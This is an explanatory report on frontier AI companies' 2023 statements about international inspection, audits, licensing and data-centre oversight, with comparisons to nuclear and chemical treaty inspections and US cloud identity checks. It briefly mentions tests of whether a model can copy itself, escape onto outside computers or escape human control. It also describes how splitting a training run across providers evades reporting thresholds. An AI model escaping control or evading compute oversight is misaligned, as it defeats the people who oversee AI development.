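# What frontier AI companies have said about international oversight and inspection, 2023 to 2026

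## What would it mean to inspect an AI company, and how can a statement about it be judged?

Frontier AI companies develop the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. Since 2023 the group has consisted mainly of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT; Anthropic, which makes Claude; Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, which makes Gemini; Meta, the owner of Facebook; and xAI, which Elon Musk founded and which makes Grok. Microsoft also belongs in the group because it develops its own models and runs data centres where other companies, including OpenAI, have trained theirs. All are American or have an American parent company. No treaty on AI gives international inspectors the right to enter their premises.

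Since 2023, people who run or represent frontier AI companies have at various times asked for an agency like the one that inspects nuclear plants, audits by independent organisations, testing by governments, and room to regulate themselves. These requests are hard to compare because speakers often use "inspection", "audit" and "testing" loosely, and because a blog post commits a company to much less than a contract does.

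### What there is to inspect

Companies train and run frontier models in data centres, buildings that hold many thousands of specialised chips. An inspector could count the chips, check who owns them and measure the power they draw. A training run is the computation, often lasting months, that produces a model from data. An inspector might want to know how large the run was and what went into it. The finished model is a very large file of numbers, which outsiders can examine by giving it tasks. Companies also use models internally, for instance to write software or do research, sometimes well before the public can use them, and customers can't see this internal use. An inspector could also read a company's safety records, such as test results, incident reports and minutes of meetings where someone approved a model's release.

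Outsiders can check some of this much more easily than the rest. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues study verification between states, which they define as any process that lets members of an agreement assess each other's compliance. They argue that chips are easier to place under verifiable controls than data or algorithms, the other main inputs to AI, because chips are physical objects. They think states could not today verify rules about what data centres compute, but could with about five years of serious effort, for example by installing special verification hardware in data centres and building a jointly checked facility that can examine sensitive computations while keeping them private. This forecast depends on infrastructure that states have yet to build, but it rests on deliberately pessimistic assumptions, including that developers will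 be able to spread a training run over many small sites with little loss of efficiency.

Inspecting hardware also answers only some of the questions. An inspector who counts chips learns roughly how much computing power a company could put into a model, but not whether the company tested the model for dangerous abilities before releasing it. To find that out, the inspector needs the model, the records, or both. When two people call for "inspection of AI", one may therefore mean visiting a data center and the other may mean spending a week reading internal documents.

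### Testing, auditing and inspecting

Suppose a company has published a promise not to release a model that can break into well-defended computer networks unaided unless certain safeguards are in place. A new model is nearly ready.

An evaluation tests what a model can do or tends to do. An outside laboratory might give the model fifty hacking exercises and count how many it completes. The count measures the model's hacking ability but doesn't show whether the company paid any attention to the result.

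In a third-party audit, an independent organisation checks whether a company's safety claims are true and whether it follows its stated practices. The auditor of this company would start from the published promise and ask for the logs, to check whether staff ran the hacking tests before the release decision, whether they tested the version that customers will get, and whether the promised safeguards are switched on. An auditor could find that the company broke its promise without ever using the model.

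Government testing access means that a company lets a state body, such as the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) or the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), test a model. The company might give the body an early version for a few weeks. Officials would then run evaluations much like the outside laboratory's, perhaps drawing on classified knowledge. Where the arrangement is voluntary, the company can decline to repeat it for the next model.

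An inspection is an examination of a site, system or record by an outside body with a right of access. For example, international inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) visit American chemical plants under the Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC), without an invitation from the owner. They tour the site, follow the process lines and compare production and inventory records with what the plant has declared, according to the *CWC Industry Inspection Preparation Handbook*, which the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) wrote for the firms concerned.

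In practice the categories overlap, since an inspector might run an evaluation while on site. Inspection differs from the others because the inspector has a right of entry. An evaluator or auditor without that right needs the company's permission, and the company can limit what it permits.

### How an international inspector gets through a company's door

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that states do not divert civilian nuclear material to weapons. These checks, known as safeguards, are based on agreements between the agency and states. Under the most common type, the state accepts checks on all nuclear material in its peaceful activities. The agency had concluded such agreements with 182 states by May 2023, according to the IAEA's *Safeguards agreements* page. According to the IAEA's guidance for governments (2014), the state must then pass the necessary laws, keep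 and report accounts of its nuclear material, and give inspectors timely access to plants and information. The agency proposes inspectors to the state by name. If the state objects, the agency proposes others, and if repeated refusals would impede inspections, the agency's Board of Governors takes up the matter. The plant's operator provides records, escorts and technical help, but the agency and the state decide who inspects. On site, the inspectors review the accounts, measure material, take samples, and check seals and surveillance equipment. If the Board finds that a state has broken its agreement, it can report the state to the UN Security Council, according to the US Department of Energy's *The Safeguards System of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (2021).

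The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, allows inspections of civilian plants as well as weapons sites, because many industrial chemicals could be used to make weapons. Under Article VI, each state declares the relevant plants every year and gives inspectors access to them. Under Article VII, it must pass laws that bind people and companies on its territory, and set up a national authority to deal with the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which carries out the inspections. Britain did so through the Chemical Weapons Act 1996. In the United States, the Bureau of Industry and Security asks the firm for consent, and officials seek a warrant if it refuses. The OPCW sends each government a list of proposed inspectors, and the treaty's *Annex on Implementation and Verification* gives the government 30 days to reject a name. The government can also object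 to an inspector later, but once it has received notice of a particular inspection, it may not seek to remove anyone from that team. The inspectors choose which items to examine and may interview staff. According to the UK government's guide for British firms, *Your company and the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2016), the firm does not choose the date, and the OPCW selects sites with an algorithm that weighs risk and the time since the last visit. Firms may cover sensitive equipment and black out unrelated information in records, with help from government escorts.

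An international right to inspect a company comes from a treaty, and national law applies it to the company. Under the regulations of BIS (2021), even the agreement that sets inspection procedures for a particular American plant is between the US government and the OPCW. No statement by an AI company can therefore create an international right of inspection. OpenAI's 2023 proposal of something like an IAEA for the most capable AI was, in this sense, a request to governments. A company can support such a right by lobbying for the treaty and the law that would carry it out, tolerate it by not opposing it and getting its records in order, or resist it in the legislature or in court. It can also let in a foreign evaluator by contract, which may be valuable, but that access lasts only as long as the contract does.

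The five states that the nuclear non-proliferation treaty recognises as nuclear-weapon states, including the United States, have a different kind of inspection agreement from other states. They offer the International Atomic Energy Agency a list of facilities, and the agency selects which ones to inspect from that list (IAEA, 2021). If AI inspection copied this arrangement exactly, inspectors would have access to an American data centre only if the US government had put it on the list.

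Inspectors who visit only what a state has declared can also miss what it has hidden. In the early 1990s undeclared nuclear material and activities came to light in two states that had comprehensive agreements, and in 1997 the IAEA's Board approved a model protocol that gives inspectors more information and broader access. Under the chemical treaty, any member state can demand a "challenge inspection" of any site in another, declared or not, at 12 hours' notice. No state had ever done so when the UK government wrote its guide. An AI proposal that covers only the training runs a company reports would have the same gap, and the history of both treaties gives some reason to expect that closing it would be slow and politically awkward.

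### Specificity and bindingness

A statement about oversight is specific to the extent that the speaker has filled in five blanks: who inspects, what triggers an inspection, what access the inspector gets, what consequence follows, and from when. Take an invented sentence of a familiar sort:

> We support independent international inspection of the most powerful AI systems, and we will work with governments to bring it about.

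The table compares this sentence with a routine visit to an American plant that handles a Schedule 2 chemical. Schedule 2 is the treaty's list of toxic chemicals and ingredients that could be used to make weapons and have limited commercial use. Details of the visit come from BIS, the UK government and the treaty's *Annex on Implementation and Verification*.

| Blank | Routine chemical inspection | Invented sentence |
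|---|---|---|
| Who inspects? | OPCW inspectors whom the government has accepted | Someone "independent" and "international" |
| What triggers it? | For most Schedule 2 chemicals, more than 10 metric tons in any of the past three years, or expected next year; the OPCW then selects sites | "The most powerful AI systems", with no threshold |
| What access? | The declared plant site, relevant records and staff interviews, normally for up to 96 hours | Blank |
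| What consequence? | A report of findings to the government; a warrant if the firm refuses entry | Blank |
| From when? | In force since April 1997; at least 48 hours' notice of each visit | Blank |

The speaker has partly filled two of the five blanks. The gaps need not be a sign of bad faith, since an executive cannot know the notice periods of an institution that does not exist yet, and first proposals tend to be incomplete. But a company that repeats the sentence three years later, after others have drafted thresholds and access rules, has had the chance to say which of them it accepts.

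Bindingness is a separate matter: what holds the company to its words? The possible answers form a rough ladder.

1. An opinion, such as an essay or testimony in which an executive says that inspection would be a good thing. The company can change its mind and has broken nothing, which is why game theorists would suspect cheap talk.
2. A voluntary pledge. Here the company says that it will do something itself. If it fails to, critics can point to the promise, and that may be the whole of the penalty.
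3. A published company policy, with procedures and named responsibilities that outsiders can compare with what the company does. Staff may feel bound by it. Management can usually rewrite it.
4. A contract, for example with an evaluator or a government institute. The other side can enforce the terms, though it may have little wish to quarrel with a company whose cooperation it needs.
5. A statute. The legislature sets the duty and the state enforces it. The company can lobby for repeal but cannot amend the text on its own.
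6. A treaty, which binds states and reaches the company through a statute.

A company can take the first three steps alone, and it needs only one willing partner to sign a contract. It cannot enact statutes or treaties itself, so the evidence of what it wants from them is mostly how it acts once a legislator or government has proposed a specific duty.

The invented sentence sits on the lowest rung. Its second half has the form of a pledge, but "work with governments" describes almost anything a policy department does in a normal week. Suppose the company rewrote it:

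> From 1 January we will give UK AISI thirty days with every new model that we train using more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, together with our own test results, and we will not release the model until the institute has reported to us.

Every blank now has an entry (the number is a count of the arithmetic steps in training). The entry for consequence is weaker than it looks, because the company would wait for the report but could release the model however bad the report was. The company has moved up one rung on the ladder, to a voluntary pledge. Its offer counts as government testing access, because it could withdraw the offer before the next model.

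A binding text can also be vague. A law under which developers "shall undergo appropriate independent review" would be legally binding but leave most details of the review unspecified, so companies would have good reason to argue with the regulator over what counts as appropriate.

A commitment must also be specific for anyone to tell whether the company kept it. The company behind the first sentence could oppose every inspection bill for three years, saying each was the wrong bill, and still claim to be working with governments. To check the rewritten sentence, an outsider would need to know the size of the training run, what the company handed over and when, and the dates of the institute's report and the release.

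## What did the companies ask for in 2023?

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and by the following spring legislators in Washington and Brussels wanted to know what rules AI companies would accept. OpenAI's leaders asked for a national licensing agency and, eventually, an international authority with inspectors. Anthropic's chief executive wanted compulsory safety tests under a US agency. People at Google DeepMind discussed several kinds of international institution, most of them without inspectors. Meta's best-known spokesmen thought the danger was speculative and licences would do harm.

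### OpenAI's international authority

On 22 May 2023, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and his co-founders Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever set out their proposal in a short post, *Governance of superintelligence*. They used "superintelligence" to mean AI far more capable than even artificial general intelligence (AGI), a loose term for AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. They thought it conceivable that within ten years AI would exceed expert skill in most fields and do as much productive work as one of today's largest corporations.

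They asked for coordination among the leading developers, an international authority, and research into making superintelligence safe. The coordination could be a joint project run by major governments, or an agreed limit, backed by the new authority, on how fast frontier capabilities may grow each year.

The authority that OpenAI's founders proposed would have power over any project above a threshold of capability or of resources such as computing power. It could inspect systems, require audits, test whether developers met safety standards, and restrict how widely they deployed a model and how they secured it. The power to restrict deployment goes further than the IAEA's powers under its usual agreements, which do not let it order an operator to run a plant differently.

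The founders wrote that the world is "likely to eventually need" such a body, which gives no date and allows that it may never be needed. They also put no figure on the threshold. Systems on the market in 2023 seem to have fallen below it, since the founders considered their risks commensurate with those of other internet technologies. They wanted companies and open-source projects to remain free to build less capable models without licences or audits, which they called burdensome. Quartz noted at the time that it was unclear which models this would exempt. It also doubted that the nuclear agency was an encouraging precedent, because North Korea had expelled the agency's inspectors and left. The agency's director general had also said in 2019 that budget cuts and the spread of nuclear technology made it hard to keep up with inspections.

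The founders' only idea for making inspection practical was that tracking compute and energy use "could go a long way", presumably because both are hard to hide. They did not discuss what inspectors should do about an undeclared project.

OpenAI's founders proposed two interim steps. Companies could voluntarily adopt parts of what the agency might one day require, and individual countries could then put such requirements into law. OpenAI could have started that same day, but the founders did not name any requirements it would adopt or promise to adopt any. They also did not mention a treaty or explain how governments would give the agency its powers.

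The authority would focus on existential risk, meaning threats to humanity's survival, and leave other matters, such as what an AI may say, to individual countries. This division makes sense if the goal is to get many governments to sign, because states that will never agree about censorship might still agree about inspecting a few very large projects. The founders also wanted people around the world to decide democratically on the limits for AI systems, but admitted that they did not yet know how to design a mechanism for this.

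### Altman's licensing agency

Altman had testified to a Senate Judiciary subcommittee six days before the post appeared. At the hearing, Senator Dick Durbin said he could not recall large companies ever coming before senators to plead for regulation. Hendrix's *Transcript* (2023), a rush transcript of the hearing, contains a plan that is more detailed than the post's and more national in scope.

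Senator John Kennedy asked each witness to propose two or three reforms. Altman said he would create an agency to license any project above a certain scale of capabilities, enforce safety standards, and revoke licences if necessary. The standards would be specific tests that a model has to pass before release, such as a test of whether it can copy itself and escape onto outside computers. He would also require independent audits, in which experts from outside both the company and the agency would check whether the model meets the stated thresholds. These audits look more like evaluations, since the experts would measure only the model.

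Altman gave more detail on the threshold than he and his co-founders had in the post. He told Senator Jon Ossoff that the easiest threshold would be the amount of compute used to build a model, though regulators would have to adjust it as algorithms became more efficient. He preferred a threshold based on capabilities, which he thought would be more accurate but harder to define. Pressed for examples, he named a model that can manipulate people's behaviour or beliefs, and one that could help to create novel biological agents. The first might well have covered existing systems, depending on how one measured manipulation. Yet he told Senator Mazie Hirono that he wanted the licensing scheme for the approach to AGI, which "may take a long time", and not for what models could do at that point.

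Durbin asked how any authority could reach AI developed outside the United States. Altman replied that the US should act first but that "we do need something global", and cited the IAEA as precedent. He also said the US could set standards that other countries would have to work with, because advanced models depend on a chip supply chain and a limited number of competitive processors, and the US has power over the companies involved. When Senator Lindsey Graham raised China, Altman said that the controls need not come from a world organisation, so long as they had global effect.

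These remarks are compatible with the post, but the arrangement he outlined to Durbin would be much weaker in one respect, because no foreign inspector would have to enter an American company, as one might under an arrangement like the IAEA's. It would also be stronger in that foreign companies would follow American standards because they need American technology. An executive who favours "something global" could mean either arrangement.

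One witness, Christina Montgomery of IBM, told Graham that she did not think a new agency was necessary. She wanted Congress to regulate particular uses of AI through existing regulators, with the strictest rules for the riskiest uses. By contrast, Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University who also testified, asked for an international agency and a safety review before wide release, like the one the Food and Drug Administration conducts for medicines. Microsoft, OpenAI's main investor, endorsed licensing the same month in a blueprint that also covered data centres.

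### Amodei's tests

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, appeared before the same subcommittee on 25 July, worried about a nearer danger than superintelligence. Anthropic and a group of biosecurity experts had spent six months studying whether AI could supply the specialised knowledge, unavailable on Google or in textbooks, that someone would need to cause harm with biology. *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D* (Amodei, 2023) reports that existing systems could fill in some of the difficult steps, though incompletely and unreliably. He thought there was a substantial risk that AI systems would fill in all of them in two to three years. This forecast was an extrapolation, and outsiders could not check the study's finding from the testimony because Anthropic kept the details for private briefings.

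His main proposal was a "testing and auditing regime". New models would have to pass safety tests before release and at regular checkpoints during training, so that developers could deal with a dangerous ability before training went much further. The tests would focus first on misuse involving biology, computer networks and radiological materials, but they could also measure whether a system could escape human control. Anthropic and six other companies had made voluntary commitments to the White House the previous Friday, including some testing of this type. Amodei suggested that Congress go further by requiring the tests for all models and banning the deployment of those that failed.

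He also wrote that strict standards might slow AI development substantially, because developers did not know how to control AI systems well, and that this "may be a necessary outcome". Altman had endorsed revoking licences as a penalty, but he had not told the senators that their rules might slow the whole field.

Amodei proposed the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency that specialises in measurement, as the overseer. NIST isn't a regulator, so it was an odd choice for a body that would have to stop a company from releasing a product, but it fit his view that the science of testing AI was in its infancy. He thought nobody could easily find out everything a model might do without releasing it widely, and he asked Congress to fund research on measurement to make the tests meaningful.

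Amodei did not ask for an international body. In his testimony, he discussed other countries mostly as places that chips and models should not leak to. He wanted the US to secure its supply chain, from chip-making equipment to the trained models on companies' servers, and argued that the resulting lead would give America "breathing room" to impose rigorous standards on its own companies. This reasoning makes strict oversight at home depend on keeping rivals behind, whereas an international inspectorate would depend on rivals accepting the same oversight.

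The table sets OpenAI's post and Amodei's testimony against the five blanks.

| Blank | OpenAI's post | Amodei's testimony |
|---|---|---|
| Who inspects? | An international authority that does not exist yet | NIST oversees the tests, with help from other agencies; the testers themselves are open |
| What triggers it? | A threshold of capability or compute, with no figure | New and more powerful models; elsewhere, "all models" |
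| What access? | Inspection of "systems", audits and tests; nothing on sites, records or staff | The model, at checkpoints during training and before release; nothing on company records |
| What consequence? | Limits on deployment and required levels of security; nothing on refusal | No release until the model passes |
| From when? | "Eventually" | No date, but he expected the danger in two to three years |

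Amodei's proposal was more detailed than that of OpenAI's founders. A legislative drafter could have started work from his testimony, mainly because it ties a specific consequence to a model's release. OpenAI's founders did not specify the threshold, the rights of access or the penalty for refusing entry. They were also describing an institution that would be far harder to create, and only they asked for an international one. Both proposals fall in the least binding category.

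### Google DeepMind's four institutions

In July 2023 Ho, Barnhart and colleagues (2023), in *International Institutions for Advanced AI*, examined what international bodies could do about AI and grouped the work into four models:

- A Commission on Frontier AI would assess the opportunities and risks of advanced AI and try to build agreement among experts. The precedent is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC).
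- An Advanced AI Governance Organization would set international safety standards, help states to apply them, and possibly monitor compliance.
- A Frontier AI Collaborative, a partnership of governments and companies, would develop or acquire advanced AI and give access to countries that would otherwise go without. It could end up spreading dangerous capabilities as well.
- An AI Safety Project would give leading researchers computing power and access to advanced models for work on safety. The comparison is with CERN, the European particle physics laboratory. Companies might not grant enough access, and the project might draw safety researchers away from them.

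Only the Governance Organization could have inspectors, and Ho and colleagues described a range of ways it might monitor states. In the least intrusive, states would report on their own compliance, as they do under the Paris climate agreement. A more intrusive option would follow the International Civil Aviation Organization, which checks whether states have adopted good rules and in some cases whether they enforce them. In the most intrusive, inspectors would look for large data centres and visit them, partly as the IAEA does with nuclear plants. Ho and colleagues wrote only that "some observers have asked" whether such oversight might be necessary. They added that states may find it harder to agree on more intrusive monitoring.

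The paper examined in more detail than OpenAI's founders had why a state would join an international AI organisation. Members might get access to advanced AI or computing resources. They might also refuse AI imports from countries the organisation had not certified, much as states refuse flights from places that lack civil aviation certification. Some states would still hold back, fearing that others would cheat in secret or that inspectors would leak secrets to an adversary. Security procedures could partly reduce the risk of leaks. Standards also take a long time to negotiate, and a frontier model may be outdated a year later.

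The paper is poor evidence of what Google DeepMind wanted. Three of its eleven authors worked there, one worked at OpenAI, another did contract work for it, and the rest came mainly from universities. The paper describes idealised models and open questions, and makes no commitment for any employer. It does show that people inside two frontier companies had thought about inspection in some detail by the summer of 2023, including why it might fail.

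Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, spoke for the company in an interview with the Guardian that October, shortly before a UK government summit on AI safety. He said oversight could begin with a body like the IPCC (Milmo 2023, *Treat risks of AI as seriously as climate crisis*). In remarks that OODA Loop reproduced, he added that he would eventually like a CERN for AI safety, and "maybe" one day some equivalent of the IAEA "which actually audits these things". These three bodies correspond to three of Ho and colleagues' four models, and he put the one with inspectors last.

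According to Slashdot's *AI Risk Must Be Treated As Seriously As Climate Crisis* (2023), he thought none of the analogies applied directly to AI, though existing institutions offered valuable lessons. Current systems did not worry him, but the next few generations might, once they could plan and remember. If he was right, his timetable might be too slow, since building a panel, a laboratory and an inspectorate one after another could easily take longer than developing a few generations of AI models.

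### A panel without inspectors

Shortly before Hassabis invoked the IPCC that autumn, Mustafa Suleyman and Eric Schmidt had called for an international body modelled on it to monitor AI, according to International Business Times UK's *Google DeepMind Chief Believes AI Risk Is Similar To Climate Crisis*. Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, was by then running a company called Inflection, and Schmidt was a former head of Google.

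The IPCC assesses published research and reports its conclusions to governments. It has no inspectors and cannot order anyone to do anything. Governments that disagree about whether AI poses a danger are unlikely to let foreigners into data centres to look for it, but a respected panel like the IPCC might bring them closer to agreement. Ho and colleagues made a similar case for their commission, arguing that agreement about the risks could create a shared wish to reduce them.

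They also saw why such a panel might disappoint. The IPCC's recent assessment drew on about 14,000 scientific papers, but there was little research on the risks of advanced AI for a panel to review. The companies also hold much of the best evidence, as Anthropic's unpublished study of biology illustrates. A panel with no right to see such work would have to rely on whatever the companies chose to share. An inspectorate could demand access, but states would first have to agree to create one, so a panel was more achievable, though less informative.

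### Meta's objection

Meta's spokesmen disputed that AI was advanced enough to justify the alarm. Yann LeCun, then the company's chief AI scientist, told the Financial Times in October 2023 that debating existential risk was premature because nobody yet had a design for a system that could learn as well as a cat. Nick Clegg, then its president of global affairs, said on BBC radio in July 2023 that the hype had run ahead of the technology and that existing models were in many ways quite stupid.

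They also had a separate argument about competition. Meta had just released Llama 2, which most people and companies could download and run for free. LeCun believed that strict rules on developing AI would leave the technology in the hands of a few large companies, and he accused the companies asking for such rules of seeking regulatory capture, meaning that they wanted regulation because it would keep competitors out. A licence costs a university group or a start-up a far larger share of its budget than it costs OpenAI.

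Altman and his colleagues partly addressed this concern, both in the post and before the Senate, by exempting smaller developers and open-source projects below the threshold. The exemption would not cover an open model above the threshold. Once thousands of people hold copies of a model, its developer can no longer withdraw it or limit what they do with it, so an authority with the power to restrict deployment could do so only by forbidding the open release. Amodei came close to saying this when he listed "uncontrolled release" alongside theft as a way for trained models to leave the country. Meta therefore had good reason to fear for open models, whatever its motives.

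Whether the restriction would be worthwhile depends largely on how soon dangerous capabilities would arrive. If they were decades away, as LeCun's comparison with the cat suggests, a licensing scheme would burden open developers for many years without any benefit. If Amodei's estimate of two to three years was closer, waiting for proof would mean waiting until people could already download the dangerous model. Neither man had strong evidence in 2023. Each position suited the business of the company that held it, so self-interest gives no reason to prefer either one.

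### What OpenAI asked for in Brussels

The European Union already had a draft law, the AI Act, which placed its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems. In *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation*, published in TIME magazine on 20 June 2023, Perrigo (2023) reported that OpenAI had worked to weaken the Act while publicly calling for stronger rules. He based this on documents that TIME had obtained from the European Commission through freedom of information requests, and found that OpenAI had wanted to keep its tools out of the high-risk category. According to Digital Watch's *OpenAI’s lobbying efforts*, some of the amendments OpenAI proposed appeared in the version that the European Parliament approved on 14 June, ahead of final negotiations.

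Daniel Leufer, a policy analyst at the digital rights group Access Now, read the white paper that OpenAI had sent to officials and told TIME that its message amounted to "trust us to self-regulate".

OpenAI replied that European policymakers had asked for its views. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Lobbied for Amendments to EU's AI Act* quotes the company's statement that it gave them an overview in September 2022 of how it deployed systems like GPT-3 safely, and that it had commented on the draft Act based on that experience. OpenAI also demonstrated ChatGPT's safety features to EU officials in late March 2023.

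The reply explains how the conversation began but doesn't answer the charge, because a company that officials have consulted can still ask them for lighter rules. The charge of hypocrisy is harder to sustain, because a company could hold the positions in both the white paper and the superintelligence post without contradiction. OpenAI sent the white paper eight months before the post, and it was about much weaker systems. The post itself opposes licences and audits for systems below the threshold.

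Holding both positions was also convenient for OpenAI, because the AI Act could impose legal duties on products it was already selling, while the international authority would have governed systems that nobody had yet built. In late May, Altman warned that OpenAI might leave the EU if it could not comply with the Act, but within days he said it had no plans to leave.

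## What did Microsoft's 2023 blueprint propose for AI data centres?

Microsoft's *Governing AI* (2023), a policy blueprint with a foreword by the company's president, Brad Smith, proposed licensing the data centres where developers train and run the most capable AI models. This would be in addition to a licence for the models themselves, which Altman had called for in his Senate testimony in May 2023 and which Microsoft endorsed nine days later. The licensing agency Altman described would have to find out who was training powerful models. Microsoft suggested that data-centre operators could help, since nobody can train such a model without a very large number of chips.

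Smith (2023) repeated the main proposals in *Developing and deploying AI responsibly*, his written testimony to the same Senate subcommittee that September. He also supported a plan by Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley for an independent body that would license and audit AI developers. Blumenthal hoped to pass legislation by the end of the year, according to Quartz (2023), but Congress did not do so.

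### Applications, models and infrastructure

Microsoft argued that the law should assign companies duties according to which parts of the technology they control: applications, models or infrastructure. Applications are the products people use, such as ChatGPT. Each one runs on a model, such as GPT-4, which many applications can share. Infrastructure means the data centres. OpenAI, for example, developed GPT-4 on a supercomputer that Microsoft had built exclusively for it near Des Moines, Iowa, with more than 10,000 advanced graphics chips.

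| Layer | Who has the duty | Main duty |
|---|---|---|
| Applications | Companies that build or use them | Obey existing law |
| Highly capable models | The developer | Get a licence, test before release, monitor afterwards |
| Infrastructure for those models | The data-centre operator | Get a licence, secure the site, check customers, be able to intervene |

Microsoft thought existing law would often be enough for applications. For example, a bank may not discriminate by race when it grants mortgages, even if it uses AI to decide. The company wanted new law for the other two layers, preferably under a new government agency, but only where "highly capable" models were involved.

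### The two licences

The developer of a highly capable model would apply for the first licence. It would tell the regulator before it began a large training run, assess the model for dangerous or unexpected abilities, and have its own staff and outside experts test the model before release, with several checkpoints along the way. The developer could then deploy the model only for permitted uses, in a licensed data centre, and would have to keep monitoring it. At the September hearing, Smith compared this to aviation, where Boeing can't sell a new plane to United Airlines until the Federal Aviation Administration has certified it as safe, the Seattle radio station KUOW reported.

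Microsoft did not say exactly which models would count as highly capable. Like Altman, it preferred a threshold based on capabilities but was willing to start with one based on compute.

Data centre operators applying for the second licence would have to show that they had adequate cybersecurity, physical security and "safety architecture", and possibly that they complied with export controls. Once licensed, an operator would have to protect the models from attack and exchange intelligence about threats with the developer and the regulator. It would also have to check who was using any model that served sensitive purposes. If an AI system controlled something like a power grid, the operator would need a way to step in when the application's own safeguards failed. Microsoft called such safeguards "safety brakes", after the device that catches a lift when its cable breaks.

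For inspection, the most useful part of the blueprint is its suggestion that data centre operators report any use of compute large enough for a big training run, so that the regulator can investigate. The regulator could check these reports against the notices that developers submit independently, and identify large runs that no developer had disclosed.

Microsoft gave more practical detail than OpenAI's founders had, naming the places where a regulator could apply the rules and the specific duties of their operators. It did not specify a numerical threshold or a starting date, and it did not propose any right for inspectors to enter a data centre. As part of the licensing plan, Microsoft committed to share its expertise with governments setting the threshold, help them define the requirements, and support enforcement. None of these commitments would subject Microsoft's own data centres to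 the proposed duties before a law did.

The plan's international proposals were also modest. Smith wanted countries with similar goals to recognise each other's safety evaluations, so that a system found safe in one could qualify as safe in another. He pointed to the common aviation standards that let a plane fly from Brussels to New York without a refit. Under such an arrangement, each government would rely on the other's regulator, so foreign inspectors would not need to visit US data centres.

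### Know your customer, cloud and content

Banks have to verify who their customers are, judge how risky each one is, and monitor transactions for signs of crime. This is the "know your customer" principle, and its purpose is to stop criminals and terrorists from using banks without the banks' knowledge. Microsoft proposed a version for AI with three parts, which it called KY3C:

- Know your customer: in sensitive cases, the company that deals directly with a user, whether it runs the data centre, the model or the application, would check who the user is.
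- Know your cloud: a developer would have to make sure that its model ran only in licensed data centres.
- Know your content: people would be told, through a label or watermark, when AI had produced an image or recording.

Microsoft said little about how a customer check would work. The US Commerce Department supplied much of the missing detail on 29 January 2024 in *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024), the Bureau of Industry and Security's proposed rule for American firms that rent out computing power. The rule's identity checks go back to an order that President Trump signed in January 2021 because foreign hackers were renting American servers and moving on before investigators could trace them. President Biden's October 2023 order on AI added a duty to report large training runs by foreign customers.

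Suppose that a foreign company wants to rent 30,000 chips from an American cloud firm for 100 days. If each chip performs about 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> useful operations a second, the customer can carry out

30,000 × (4 × 10<sup>14</sup>) × 8,640,000 seconds ≈ 1.04 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations.

The department had not yet set its threshold, so suppose also that it chose 10<sup>26</sup>. The customer's run would then be just large enough to report.

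When a customer applied for an account, the cloud firm would collect its name, address, email addresses, telephone numbers, internet addresses, and means and source of payment. It would collect the same details for anyone who owned at least 25 percent of the customer or exercised substantial control over it. The firm could choose how to verify these identities, as long as it formed a reasonable belief about who the people were. It would also need a written procedure for customers it could not verify, which might mean refusing the account or monitoring it more closely.

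The firm would then record what evidence the customer provided, how staff checked it, and how they resolved any discrepancies. It would keep this record for two years after the customer last used the account or closed it.

Finally, the firm would report the training run and the customer's identifying details to the department. It would have to report even a run that the customer had never mentioned, if it had reason to know about it. The Bureau of Industry and Security defined "knowledge" to include awareness that something was highly probable, and officials could infer that awareness from a firm's wilful avoidance of the facts. A firm could therefore not protect itself by not asking what a customer was doing with 30,000 chips. Violations could bring civil penalties, or criminal ones if they were deliberate.

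The firm might still know very little about the model. The software industry association SIIA (2024) argued in comments on export controls that customers have legitimate business reasons to keep such details from their cloud provider, and that in the vast majority of cases they do so. The firm can work out from its own records how many operations the customer could have performed, but it may be unable to tell whether the customer trained one large model or fifty small ones, or ran a finished model for paying users.

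An inspector from the department could read the written description of the firm's checks and point out shortcomings. The firm would also have to certify every year that its procedures were up to date, and state how often it had failed to verify a foreign customer. An inspector who could also see the customer's file and billing records could compare the chips rented with the run reported, or trace the payments to see whether they came from the declared owner. None of these checks would show whether the model was dangerous.

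A customer could also avoid the report by splitting a training run between two firms. If it rented 15,000 chips from each, each firm would see only about 5 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations, half the assumed threshold, although the split run would be harder to manage. The department also excluded the foreign subsidiaries of American cloud firms. CSET (2024), a research centre at Georgetown University, criticised the choice to monitor training more closely than use. It pointed out that a foreign hacker can do damage with an existing open-source model, which involves no training run to report.

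The proposal also covered much less than the blueprint. It required reports only on foreign customers, so OpenAI could have trained its next model in Iowa without anyone having to report it. Microsoft's two licences would have covered OpenAI as the developer and Microsoft as the operator. The government took up the blueprint's idea of having American cloud firms monitor foreign customers, but left out regulatory oversight of American AI companies.

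### Who gains from a licence

Microsoft had commercial reasons to favour its plan. It rents computing power to AI developers, and a rule that they must use licensed data centres would send business to licence holders. Some of the duties would also cost Microsoft relatively little, since, as Smith noted, leading cloud providers already look for malicious users and close their accounts. A law that divides duties by layer also makes it harder to blame the data-centre operator when a bank misuses loan software.

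GeekWire's *How can humanity reap AI's rewards and minimize its risks?* objected that a licensing programme could shield established companies from competition. Microsoft had nearly 350 employees working on responsible AI, which few other companies could match. LeCun made a similar argument about regulatory capture, but Microsoft could gain both as an AI developer and as a data centre provider.

The blueprint partly answers this objection. The model licence would apply only to a small number of very advanced models. Developers could choose among several licensed data centres or build and license their own. Microsoft also wrote that an operator would not need to be a cloud company of Microsoft's size to qualify, and that a power company, for example, might get a licence for the computers that run its grid.

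This shows that competitors would be allowed to apply, but the objection is about whether they could afford to, and the blueprint does not estimate the cost. Like the authority that OpenAI's founders proposed, the licences would leave little room for open models above the threshold, since developers could deploy them only in licensed data centres. Smith acknowledged that licensing could have serious consequences for open-source models and said that they needed deep consideration, but he did not propose a solution.

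A rule that only a few companies can satisfy is easier to enforce, but a legislator would have good reason to get the security requirements from someone who does not sell licensed data-centre space.

### What became of the customer checks

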